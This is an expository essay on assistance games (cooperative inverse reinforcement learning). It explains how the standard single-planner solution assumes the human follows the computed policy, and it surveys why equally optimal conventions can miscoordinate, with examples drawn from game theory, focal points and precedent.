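# Equilibrium selection in assistance games and the assumption that the human follows the computed policy

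## What does the planner assume about the human?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together on the person's goal. The machine is usually called the robot, even if it has no body. Both players receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff rewards, so the robot has to infer the goal from her actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and many papers still call it CIRL after that title. The paper was motivated by value alignment, the problem of getting artificial systems to pursue what people actually want. People are bad at writing down what they want as an objective, so the idea is to build a robot that starts out unsure of the objective and benefits from learning it.

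The human and the robot agree about which outcomes are good, but they can still fail to coordinate. The robot can learn from a human action only if it has some idea of when she would take it, and she can choose well only if she has some idea of how the robot will respond. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own policy. A game can have many equilibria, and equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players will play. The standard way of solving assistance games doesn't address that question. It computes one best pair of policies, as if a single planner controlled both players, and the result holds if the human follows her policy in that pair.

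### The game and its value

In the formal definition of an assistance game, both players see the world state s. At each step the human chooses an action a_H and the robot an action a_R, and a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state. The reward parameters θ encode what the human wants, and only she observes them. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Both know the distribution from which the first state and θ are drawn, so the robot starts with the correct probability for each possible goal. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

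θ stands for very different things in different papers. In the cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), θ is one of two recipes, a sandwich or a tomato soup. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), θ is the house the human wants to build in Minecraft, out of more than 10^400 possible houses.

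A policy is a complete rule for acting. The human's policy π_H takes in θ and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. The robot's policy π_R has only the history to go on. A joint policy is one of each, and its value is the expected total of discounted rewards:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

The expectation E averages over θ, the first state, and any later chance events. A joint policy is optimal if no other joint policy has a higher J. A robot policy is a best response to a fixed human policy if it maximizes J given that human policy.

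A small two-signal game has all of these parts. It adapts an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), in which a human presses a coloured button and a robot has to work out which object she is asking for. In the two-signal game, the human wants item A or item B with equal probability. She presses a red or a blue button, with no penalty for either. The robot sees which button she pressed, then brings A, B, or a tray with both. The right item earns 1, the wrong item earns 0, and the tray earns 0.6 whichever item she wanted.

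The human has four possible policies here, because a policy assigns one of two buttons to each of two wants. The robot has nine, because its policy assigns one of three deliveries to each of the two buttons. That makes 36 joint policies, which is few enough to check by hand, but the number grows fast in larger games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games of this one-signal form and counts M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) joint policies for N wants, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions. With ten of each, there are 10^20.

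### Why two players are harder than one

The theory of a single agent with incomplete information is well developed. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that cannot fully see the state of the world. After each action, the state changes with known probabilities, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that carries some information about the state. The agent can keep a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update b by Bayes' rule as observations come in. An optimal policy needs only the current belief as input, so the agent does not have to remember every observation.

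Some versions of the robot's problem are ordinary POMDPs. Malik and colleagues describe a cook who picks each ingredient by looking only at the recipe she wants and at what is already on the counter. Because her rule does not depend on the robot's policy, the robot can treat her as part of the environment and the recipe as the hidden part of the state. A cook who thinks about what the robot will conclude from her choice of ingredient has no such rule. Her best action depends on how the robot interprets actions, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she chooses them. Fisac and colleagues describe the resulting infinite regress, in which the robot needs a belief about her goal, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on.

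The decentralised POMDP is a general model for teams whose members see different things. It is far harder to solve than a POMDP. The problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

### One planner for both players

The way around this came from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied teams of controllers, such as those in sensor networks and smart grids, that share one cost function but hold different data. They introduced a fictitious coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers have in common. Because the right action for a controller may depend on data the coordinator can't see, the coordinator issues a prescription, a rule that maps the controller's private data to an action. The controller applies the rule to its data and takes the resulting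 action. Nayyar and colleagues call the controllers in this coordinated system "passive".

In one example, two controllers share a binary observation, and each also has a private binary observation. A brute-force search has to compare 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared observation separately, with 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it compares only 32. The general proof sets up the coordinated system, shows that the coordinator faces a POMDP, solves that POMDP, shows that each strategy in either system has a counterpart in the other that performs equally well, and translates the solution back to the original team.

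Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw that an assistance game is an especially convenient case because its only private information is θ, which never changes.

1. It holds a belief b over θ, which at the start is the common prior. The world state is visible to everyone.
2. It chooses a pair (δ, a_R). The prescription δ assigns a human action to every possible θ. The robot has no private information, so for the robot the coordinator names an action outright.
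3. The human looks up her own θ in δ and takes the action δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees her action and the next world state, and revises b.
5. It chooses the next pair on the basis of the new belief.

The theorem is that for every pair of policies in the game there is a coordinator policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards. The coordinator can copy any human policy by prescribing, at each point in the history, what that policy would do for each θ. Conversely, the robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can run the coordinator's calculation itself. The human can run it too and apply the resulting δ to her own θ. An optimal coordinator policy therefore yields an optimal joint policy.

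In that last step, "can" means only that a policy exists by which the human would carry out the coordinator's plan. The proof does not establish whether a person would adopt that policy.

### How the belief treats the prescription

The assumption enters the calculation in step 4. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a human with that θ would have taken the observed action. For a robot in a kitchen, that chance is a fact about people, and somebody would have to measure it. The coordinator has no need to measure anything, having just written the rule that the human follows. The chance is 1 if δ(θ) is the action she took, and 0 if it is any other. The update becomes

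b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) · 1[δ(θ) = a_H]

where 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, and ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In words: strike out every goal for which the prescription named a different action, and share the probability among the rest. The appendix of Nayyar and colleagues has the same construction for the general case, an indicator multiplied by the prior belief.

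This formula does not account for a human who presses the wrong button by accident, misunderstands, or follows a rule other than δ. If δ assigns red to A and blue to B, one press of red raises the belief in A from 1/2 to 1, whatever the reason for the press.

An action therefore has no fixed evidential weight. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that how the robot's belief changes depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies, in which a paperclip is worth θ, uniform between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a human who maximises her immediate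 reward makes two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that expects this behaviour follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best policy against this robot is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that expects her to maximise immediate reward would infer from one paperclip and one staple that θ is exactly 0.5, while a robot that expects the better policy would infer only that θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

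The formula also fails to give a new belief if the human takes an action that δ assigns to none of the goals still in play, because every product is then 0 and the rescaling divides 0 by 0. Nayyar and colleagues restrict their formula to histories of non-zero probability, which is harmless when the controllers are devices that execute their prescriptions but less so when one of them is a person. If we add a green button to the two-signal game, a prescription for two wants can use at most two buttons, so at least one button is always unused, and pressing it would leave the coordinator without a belief. The optimal value J can't determine how the robot should respond to that press either, because the press never happens under the prescription and so the response doesn't affect J. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find a milder form of the problem in a block-building task, where some placements are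 very unlikely under every goal. They leave such actions out of their analysis and remark that a robot that observed one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

### The solution of the two-signal game

The two-signal game fits this form if the robot waits while the human presses a button, and the human waits while the robot makes its delivery. If p is the robot's probability that she wants A, then bringing A earns p on average, bringing B earns 1 − p, and the tray earns 0.6. The tray is therefore the best delivery when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, it is better to bring the item she is more likely to want. The coordinator compares four prescriptions.

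| Prescription | Belief after red | Belief after blue | Robot's best reply | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → red, B → blue | certainly A | certainly B | A on red, B on blue | 1 |
| A → blue, B → red | certainly B | certainly A | B on red, A on blue | 1 |
| A → red, B → red | A or B, 1/2 each | undefined | tray on red | 0.6 |
| A → blue, B → blue | undefined | A or B, 1/2 each | tray on blue | 0.6 |

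The optimal value is 1, and the first two prescriptions both reach it. Under the last two, the button press carries no information, but they can still be part of an equilibrium. If the robot brings the tray after either button, the human gains nothing by pressing a different one, and if she always presses the same button, the robot can do no better than bringing the tray. A planner that controls both players avoids these equilibria by picking one of the rows worth 1 and instructing both players accordingly.

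Suppose it picks the first row, and the human follows the instruction only with probability q, pressing the other button the rest of the time. The robot's belief still jumps to certainty after every press, and the team earns q on average. Bringing the tray earns 0.6 without any signal, so the robot's half of an optimal joint policy beats ignoring the human only if she follows her half more than 60 percent of the time. If she presses at random, the team earns 0.5. A robot that knew this would keep its belief at 1/2 and bring the tray.

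### What the calculation is still good for

No joint policy has a higher J than the optimal one, so the optimal value is an upper bound on how well any human and robot can do on average. If a person and a robot average 0.6 in the two-signal game, the task doesn't limit them to that score, because the optimal value is 1.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who repeat a one-signal game many times while what the human wants changes from round to round. They measure success by *assistance regret*, which is how far the total reward falls short of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned in hindsight. To separate the difficulty of computing from the difficulty of coordinating, they first let an idealised "meta-player" control both policies. Even then, no algorithm with a polynomial running time per round can in general match more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of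 the benchmark, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. They then have the players act separately, with the human privately running the meta-player's algorithm and playing the human half of its output. The guarantee for separate players is an advance on central control, but it still covers only a human who runs the algorithm written for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive from the reduction that some optimal joint policy uses only the world state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself on the human's side. The belief is in this sense a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it holds everything in the history that matters for acting well. This result is about the two policies together. Nayyar and colleagues point out, for their general model, that if one controller follows an arbitrary strategy that uses the whole shared history,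 the best response may have to use the whole history too. For example, if a human swaps the meanings of her two buttons every round, the robot has to know which round it is in to serve her, and a belief about the item she wants now does not include that.

The coordinator's problem is easier to compute than a general decentralised POMDP because its hidden state is just θ and doesn't include each player's history of observations. The number of states is therefore the number of world states times the number of goals, and any POMDP algorithm applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem can still be very challenging. The main difficulty is the number of prescriptions. Malik and colleagues give the number of actions open to the coordinator as |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|, where the bars count the human's actions, the goals and the robot's actions. In their kitchen example, the human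 and the robot can each prepare one of three ingredients or nothing, so with two recipes the coordinator chooses among 4² · 4 = 64 pairs of a prescription and a robot action at every step. With ten recipes it would choose among about 4.2 million. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through prescriptions by using the fact that the human knows θ. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can work out her best action for each θ directly. This reduces the number of actions to |A_R|, which is four in the kitchen, and the answer is still optimal.

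The robot's plan is optimal for a human who always picks the best action given that plan. Malik and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and extend the method to humans who err in a known way. Even with this extension, the method cannot solve large problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still judge planning over beliefs to be intractable for a robot that has to act in real time, outside special classes of games. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a prescription would need an entry for each of the 10^400 possible houses. They fix a model of the human and train a best response to it, rather than computing an optimal pair of policies.

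### What the authors claimed in 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues openly acknowledge the assumption when they introduce the optimal pair. They say that computing it is not the same as "solving" the game, because a robot in the real world has to deal with coordination problems and with uncertainty about the other player's strategy. The optimal pair is the best that the two can do if they can "coordinate perfectly" before the human learns θ. The timing matters because a human who already knew that she wanted A could not agree on a code for A and B without revealing what she wanted, whereas two players who meet before she learns θ can settle the whole prescription.

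They go further in their conclusion, writing that the centralised computation assumes one can program both actors to follow a set policy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They still see one practical use for it, which is to train people to be better teachers of robots. Such training would in effect make the assumption true by teaching people to follow the policy. A year later, Fisac and colleagues connected the same condition to the regress of beliefs about beliefs. The reduction ends the regress if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the start, and they consider neither assumption trivial with human players.

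The theorem therefore describes what a team could achieve after a perfect briefing, not how people behave. The 2016 paper calls it important for future research to study how two independent players might arrive at policies that are best responses to each other without the briefing. In a footnote, it also mentions that a coordination problem arises when a game has several optimal pairs, and leaves the matter to future work. The two-signal game has this problem because it has two optimal pairs.

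## Why can two optimal players fail together?

The two optimal pairs in the two-signal game differ only in what the buttons mean. Under the red-for-A convention, the human presses red when she wants A and blue when she wants B, and the robot reads the buttons the same way. Under the red-for-B convention, both meanings are swapped. Suppose the human plays her half of the red-for-A pair while the robot plays its half of the red-for-B pair. When she wants A, she presses red and gets B, and the reverse happens when she wants B. The team earns 0 every time, although each player is following half of a joint policy worth 1.

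*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013, first published in 1996) described this difficulty for teams of artificial agents long before anyone had defined the assistance game. In its example, two agents each move left or right, and both score 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. Either agent can easily work out that the best joint actions are both-left and both-right, but that gives it no reason to go left rather than right. Boutilier defines the *coordination problem* as ensuring that the agents' separate choices together form an optimal joint action. He equates its general form with what game theorists call equilibrium selection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the matter aside in a footnote that refers to his later paper, *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999).

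A central planner never faces this problem, because it can pick either pair and instruct both players. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a shared-payoff game as a single decision problem preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select.

### Where the extra solutions come from

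The simplest cause is a set of signals with no meaning of their own. If swapping two buttons changes no reward, then swapping them throughout an optimal joint policy gives another optimal joint policy. Agents that learn together can settle on codes that outsiders find very odd. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that learned to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The agents hinted "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

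Roles can also be interchangeable. Suppose a sandwich needs bread and meat, and either player can prepare either ingredient equally fast. In one optimal pair the human prepares the bread and the robot the meat, and in another they do the reverse. If the players follow different plans, both prepare bread or both prepare meat. Learning θ does not remove the problem, because this can happen even if the robot knows exactly what the human wants. *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?* (2026) finds the same problem for two agents who pool their clues about where to search. They then share the same belief, but that belief alone does not determine which agent should go to which target. Likewise, the robot's belief about θ can contain everything the robot needs to act within one optimal pair, but it does not determine which pair to use.

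Timing also produces ties. If two players meet at a narrow doorway, either can go first while the other waits, and both orders take equally long. If both wait or both go, neither gets through. Many timing ties are only approximate. A person and a robot who have to lift a table together can lift on the count of three or one beat later. With a discount factor below 1, the earlier lift is worth slightly more, so a planner finds a single optimum. The person may not care about one beat, but if she lifts a beat after the robot does, the table tips. The coordination problem therefore doesn't depend on an exact tie in J.

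Finally, a policy has to specify what to do in situations that never arise. With the green button added to the two-signal game, each convention leaves one button unused, and the robot can respond to that button with A, B or the tray without affecting J. There are six ways to assign two different buttons to the two wants, and each has three optimal robot policies, for a total of 18 optimal pairs.

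### Harmless ties and incompatible ones

Some ties cause no trouble. Boutilier mentions a case in which one agent has an extra action that works just like moving right. If her partner goes right, it makes no difference whether she picks the ordinary action, the extra one, or chooses randomly between them.

Suppose two policy pairs, (π_H*, π_R*) and (π_H′, π_R′), both achieve the optimal value J*. This tie matters if the players can lose value by following different pairs. If the human plays π_H′ while the robot plays π_R*, the loss from miscoordination is J* − J(π_H′, π_R*). The mismatch is harmless if this loss is zero. If the loss is positive, the two policies are incompatible even though each belongs to an optimal pair.

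The three-button game shows why this needs checking. Suppose the robot reads red as A and blue as B, while the human presses red for A and green for B. Her policy belongs to an optimal pair. She wants A half the time, and then she gets it. When she wants B, her reward depends on how the robot responds to green. The team's average reward is 1 if the robot brings B, 0.8 if it brings the tray, and 0.5 if it brings A. The planner assigned all three responses the same value because the policy it prescribed for the human never used green.

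Whether a game has incompatible optimal pairs can also depend on the size of its penalties. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80 percent of the time, then enters a door. They score 10 if both choose the victim's door and −10 if both choose the other one. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, the best they can do is ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an average score of 0. There are two such plans, always-left and always-right, and two rescuers who follow different ones split up every time and lose 20. If the penalty is only 2, the best plan is for each to follow their own signal, which averages 5.36. No other pair of rules does as well, so the rescuers can't choose optimal plans that conflict.

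### Optimal pairs and equilibria

Every optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose (π_H*, π_R*) is optimal but the human could gain by switching to another policy π_H. Her payoff is J, so J(π_H, π_R*) would be greater than J(π_H*, π_R*), which is impossible because the original pair maximizes J. The same argument works for the robot. According to *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), Marschak and Radner made this point about teams in 1972.

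This result rules out failure caused by one player changing its mind, but not failure caused by players starting out in different equilibria. The mismatched pair in the two-signal game is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise the reward from 0 to 1 by switching conventions, but if both switch, they are mismatched again. Boutilier's left-right agents can do this when they play repeatedly. If one starts by going left and the other right, each expects the other to repeat its move, so both change sides.

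However, an equilibrium need not be optimal. In one equilibrium of the two-signal game, the button press carries no information and the robot always brings the tray. This equilibrium is worth 0.6, which is below the optimum. In Boutilier's game, it is also an equilibrium for each agent to choose a side by tossing a fair coin, because the other agent then does equally well with either side. This equilibrium earns only half the optimum.

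The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Garrido-Merchán proves this with a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn 0 if both choose 0, earn K if both choose 1, and lose P if they choose differently. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium for any positive P, because if only one player switches to 1, they lose P. This equilibrium falls short of the best outcome by K, which can be any size. When a game goes on indefinitely, even a modest loss per step can add up. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives an example where the gap is 2a/(1 − β), where a is a cost and β is the discount factor, so the gap grows without limit as β approaches 1.

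By contrast, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, as *interchangeable*. If the two players choose strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

The proof is short. Let v(x, y) be the payoff to the player who wants v to be high, and suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. The maximising player can't gain by replacing x₁ with x₂ against y₁. The minimising player can't gain by replacing y₂ with y₁ against x₂. Therefore

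v(x₁, y₁) ≥ v(x₂, y₁) ≥ v(x₂, y₂).

Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives v(x₂, y₂) ≥ v(x₁, y₂) ≥ v(x₁, y₁), so all four values are equal. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) uses the same conditions, that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, to show that the exchanged pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are also equilibria.

The argument fails when both players maximize the same payoff, J. The equilibrium conditions then give J(x₁, y₁) ≥ J(x₂, y₁) and J(x₂, y₂) ≥ J(x₂, y₁). Both are upper bounds on the exchanged pair's payoff, J(x₂, y₁), so they don't prevent it from being low.

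Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, already distinguished games on this basis, calling a game solvable if its equilibria satisfy the interchangeability condition. In one of his examples of an unsolvable game, the players have no conflict of interest, since both get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. He lists three equilibria: the two matched pairs and one in which each player tosses a fair coin, which earns −4.5 on average.

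Interchangeability is not exclusive to two-player zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues prove it for a class of security games in which the defender's and attacker's payoffs need not be exact opposites. Garrido-Merchán notes that it can fail in constant-sum games with more than two players. The shared payoff in an assistance game does not guarantee interchangeability.

### What a mismatch costs

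Let p be the probability that the human uses the robot's convention in the two-signal game. Following that convention earns p on average, so the tray, which earns 0.6, is better whenever p is below 0.6. The same threshold applies to a human who follows instructions only some of the time. If p is below 0.4, the opposite convention is better still, because it earns 1 − p on average.

Boutilier's 1999 paper extends this kind of comparison to tasks with many steps. The agents reason explicitly about their coordination mechanism, including the long-term consequences of failing to coordinate. They can then decide by expected value whether to take on a coordination problem or avoid it, for example by bringing the tray.

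A robot that follows the coordinator's solution assumes that the human follows it too, so a press made under the other convention makes the robot certain of the wrong goal. A robot that allowed for both conventions would assign probability p to the item its own convention indicates, and at p = 1/2 the press would give it no information. False certainty is also hard to correct in a longer game, because a goal the robot has ruled out stays at probability 0 whatever the human does next. The robot has no reason to ask a question, since it calculates that the answer can't change anything.

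Two optimal players are more likely to fail together when there are more goals. Suppose there are n equally likely goals and n free signals, and the reward is 1 for the right item and 0 for anything else. To get 1 every time, the human must use a different signal for each goal. There are n! such conventions, and exactly one robot policy fully decodes each.

Now suppose the human and the robot each draw a convention independently at random. Whatever signal the human sends, the robot's convention is equally likely to assign it to any of the n goals. The robot therefore picks the right goal with probability 1/n, so the team earns 1/n on average.

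| Goals and signals | Conventions | Chance of a complete match | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 0.1 |

A robot that ignored the signals and always brought the same item would also earn 1/n. Two perfect codes drawn independently therefore do no better, on average, than no code. If some goals are more likely than others, they do worse, because the robot could beat 1/n by always bringing the item most often wanted.

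Assuming that people choose conventions at random is pessimistic, because they share habits and associations that make some codes more likely than others. The assumption is more accurate for agents from separate training runs, where chance can determine which convention each run learns. Garrido-Merchán describes two runs of a symbol-matching task in which one pair of agents learns "always send 0" and the other learns "always send 1". Each agent scores 1 with its own partner but 0 with an agent from the other run. Averaging the two runs' scores does not reveal this failure. A training method called other-play is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

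### What the human has to do

The coordinator's solution assumes that the human follows her prescribed policy, but she doesn't have to follow it for the pair to achieve the optimal value. If the robot is actually using a policy from an optimal pair, any best response she plays to that policy is enough.

Suppose the robot plays π_R* from the optimal pair (π_H*, π_R*), and the human plays any best response π_H. By the definition of a best response, she does at least as well against π_R* as the prescribed policy would:

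J(π_H, π_R*) ≥ J(π_H*, π_R*) = J*.

Suppose the robot plays π_R*, its part of an optimal joint policy, and the human plays a best response π_H. She does at least as well as she would by playing her own part of that joint policy, which earns J*. No joint policy can earn more, so J(π_H, π_R*) = J*. Otherwise, the team falls short of J* by exactly the amount she could have gained by switching to a best response.

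The human therefore doesn't need to know that a planner exists, let alone run its algorithm. In the three-button game, if the robot brings B after both blue and green, she can press green where the policy prescribes blue and lose nothing. In the original two-signal game, she has only one best response to a robot that uses the red-for-A convention, so she has to act as prescribed. But she can learn what to do from a label on the robot that reads "red: A, blue: B". She needs to know how the robot will respond to her, but she doesn't need to have agreed on a plan with it in advance.

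In the mismatched case, the human and the robot also play best responses, but each responds to the partner it expects, one that uses its own convention. Their conventions differ, so both expectations are wrong.

The proviso about the robot's policy is needed because if the robot always brings the tray, every human policy is a best response, but the team earns only 0.6. The proof also works with the players reversed, so if the human's policy belongs to any optimal pair, a robot that plays a best response to it earns J*. In principle, the robot could do all the adjusting, but it would have to know her policy first.

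### Mistakes and other conventions

People also press wrong buttons, forget and misjudge. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to illustrate why such errors matter more in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive tree, an AI moves first and a human opponent then tries to minimize its payoff. The AI goes right, where it expects 3, because it expects her to answer a move to the left with the choice that is worst for it. She makes a mistake and it gets 7. In the shared-payoff tree, the AI goes left because it expects the human to choose the branch worth 8 to both of them. She chooses the other branch and they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

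In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. In a shared-payoff game, the optimal pair of strategies already earns the maximum reward, J*, so a partner who departs from her half can only leave the reward unchanged or lower it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the zero-sum guarantee is why agents trained in self-play, with copies of themselves, could perform so well against human experts in games like Go without having trained with humans. They expected the same methods to do much worse in tasks that depend on collaboration.

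The human in the shared-payoff tree makes a mistake, since she chose 1 when 8 was available. A human who uses the red-for-B convention with a red-for-A robot gets an even worse result relative to the optimum, but there is nothing wrong with her policy. The two cases differ in the highest payoff that any robot could achieve with her. If it is J*, her policy belongs to an optimal pair and the loss comes from the mismatch. If it is less than J*, no robot policy can fully compensate for her actions.

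| Human in the two-signal game | Reward with a red-for-A robot | Reward with the best robot for her |
|---|---|---|
| Uses red-for-A, but slips 10 percent of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always uses red-for-B | 0 | 1 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The robot can't improve on its policy for a human who presses the wrong button by mistake. For a human who follows the other convention, the policy is exactly backwards, and the robot could recover the whole loss by changing how it interprets the buttons. Adding random errors to the planner's model of the human accounts for mistakes but misdescribes the human with the other convention, because she presses the buttons consistently.

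An average score can hide this difference. A red-for-A robot averages 0.5 both with people who all press at random and with a population split evenly between the two conventions. No robot can average more than 0.6 with the random pressers, but a robot that knew each person's convention would score 1 with everyone in the mixed population.

Carroll and colleagues describe a scene from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The human is near the plates and a finished soup, and the AI is facing a pot that still needs onions. Because of the kitchen's layout, the fastest plan is for the human to add an onion while the AI plates and delivers the soup. But an observer can guess that she is about to pick up a plate and deliver the soup herself. An AI that expects her to act optimally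 assumes she will turn back for an onion, so it keeps heading for a plate too.

Her plan is slower than the optimum, so it counts as a mistake by the test above. But if the AI fetched the onion itself, the only loss would be the difference in speed between the two ways of dividing the work. The AI in the example causes a further loss because it sticks to a division of labour that she has visibly abandoned.

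## How do people settle on one solution without talking?

Two people who share a kitchen often divide the work without discussing it because both already expect the same division. Economists and philosophers have proposed several explanations for such expectations. If one of them held for a person and a robot, the person might play her half of an optimal joint policy without being told what it is, and the planner's assumption that she follows it would be less demanding than it looks.

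### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling gave his acquaintances puzzles and reported their answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one puzzle, two people who can't communicate must name the same side of a coin, and 36 of 42 respondents chose heads. In another, two people must meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. It stands out to each player, and each expects the other to expect them to choose it. Many of his respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York ran to Grand Central, so the station might not have stood out to visitors from elsewhere.

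Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested the idea with a control group. They asked 88 people simply to answer a series of open requests, such as naming a flower, and another 90 to give the answers they thought would match an unknown partner's.

| Request | Most common answer without a partner | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
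| A flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| A colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| A number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

People agreed much more when they were trying to. They also did more than guess each other's favourites. Blue was the most common colour among people who had no partner, so anyone guessing a partner's first thought should have said blue, but most people who were trying to match said red. Likewise, 7 was the most common number without a partner, but 1 is easier to single out by a rule because it comes first. A robot that learned only which colours people like would therefore have chosen blue and failed to match most people.

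In the two-signal game, the theory of focal points predicts that players will use whichever convention the labels suggest. If item A is a strawberry and item B a blueberry, the human will probably press red for the strawberry. If the items are two identical grey boxes, the colours don't help, and she has to look for another cue, such as the order of the buttons. Both players need to know the labels, make similar associations, and expect each other to rely on them. People adjust to what they know about a partner. In experiments with subjects from different countries, how much people relied on common words depended on what they knew about where their partner lived. A person meeting an unfamiliar robot has little idea what stands out to it.

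Unlike the participants in these experiments, a robot's designer can survey people first. Suppose 87 percent of people would press red for the strawberry and the rest would press blue. Two people drawn at random would use the same convention about 77 percent of the time, but a robot built to follow the majority would earn 0.87 on average. If only 59 percent used the majority convention, it could still be a focal point, but the robot would do slightly better by always bringing the tray.

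### Precedent

Labels matter less once people have solved the same problem before. The philosopher David Lewis gives an account of this in *Convention* (1969), where he defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring coordination problem. Almost everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, and each person prefers to conform as long as the others do. These facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. There must also be another regularity that would have worked, such as driving on the other side of the road.

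Lewis used the account to explain how signals get their meaning. In his example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the belfry if the British troops are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere reads the signal and warns the countryside. The opposite code would have worked equally well. Without the tray, the two-signal game has the same structure.

Lewis's account predicts that the players will follow the red-for-A convention if people in their position have followed it before, and that each success will strengthen their expectation that others will follow it. It makes no prediction for a first meeting with no precedent, where Lewis falls back on salience. Precedent also requires both players to know the relevant history and to agree on which past cases resemble the present one. The human's history is with other people and other machines, while the robot's may be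 a million training games with a copy of itself, in which red always meant B. Each then has a precedent and expects the other to follow it, but the two precedents conflict. If they keep playing and both adapt, they may build a shared precedent, but Lewis's definition doesn't guarantee it.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) proposes criteria for selecting an equilibrium from the payoffs alone. One is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. When the players share one reward, this means J is higher. In the two-signal game, both conventions payoff-dominate the equilibria in which the button carries no information, but they have the same value, so payoff dominance can't choose between them. Even when it can, the players need to know the payoffs, and each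 has to trust the other to apply the criterion.

The other criterion, risk dominance, takes into account what a player stands to lose if the partner does something else. In a game with two players and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose by switching while the other stays. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes for the stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 whatever the other does. The product is (4 − 3)² = 1 for the stag and (3 − 0)² = 9 for the hare, so hunting hares is risk-dominant even though hunting the stag together is payoff-dominant.

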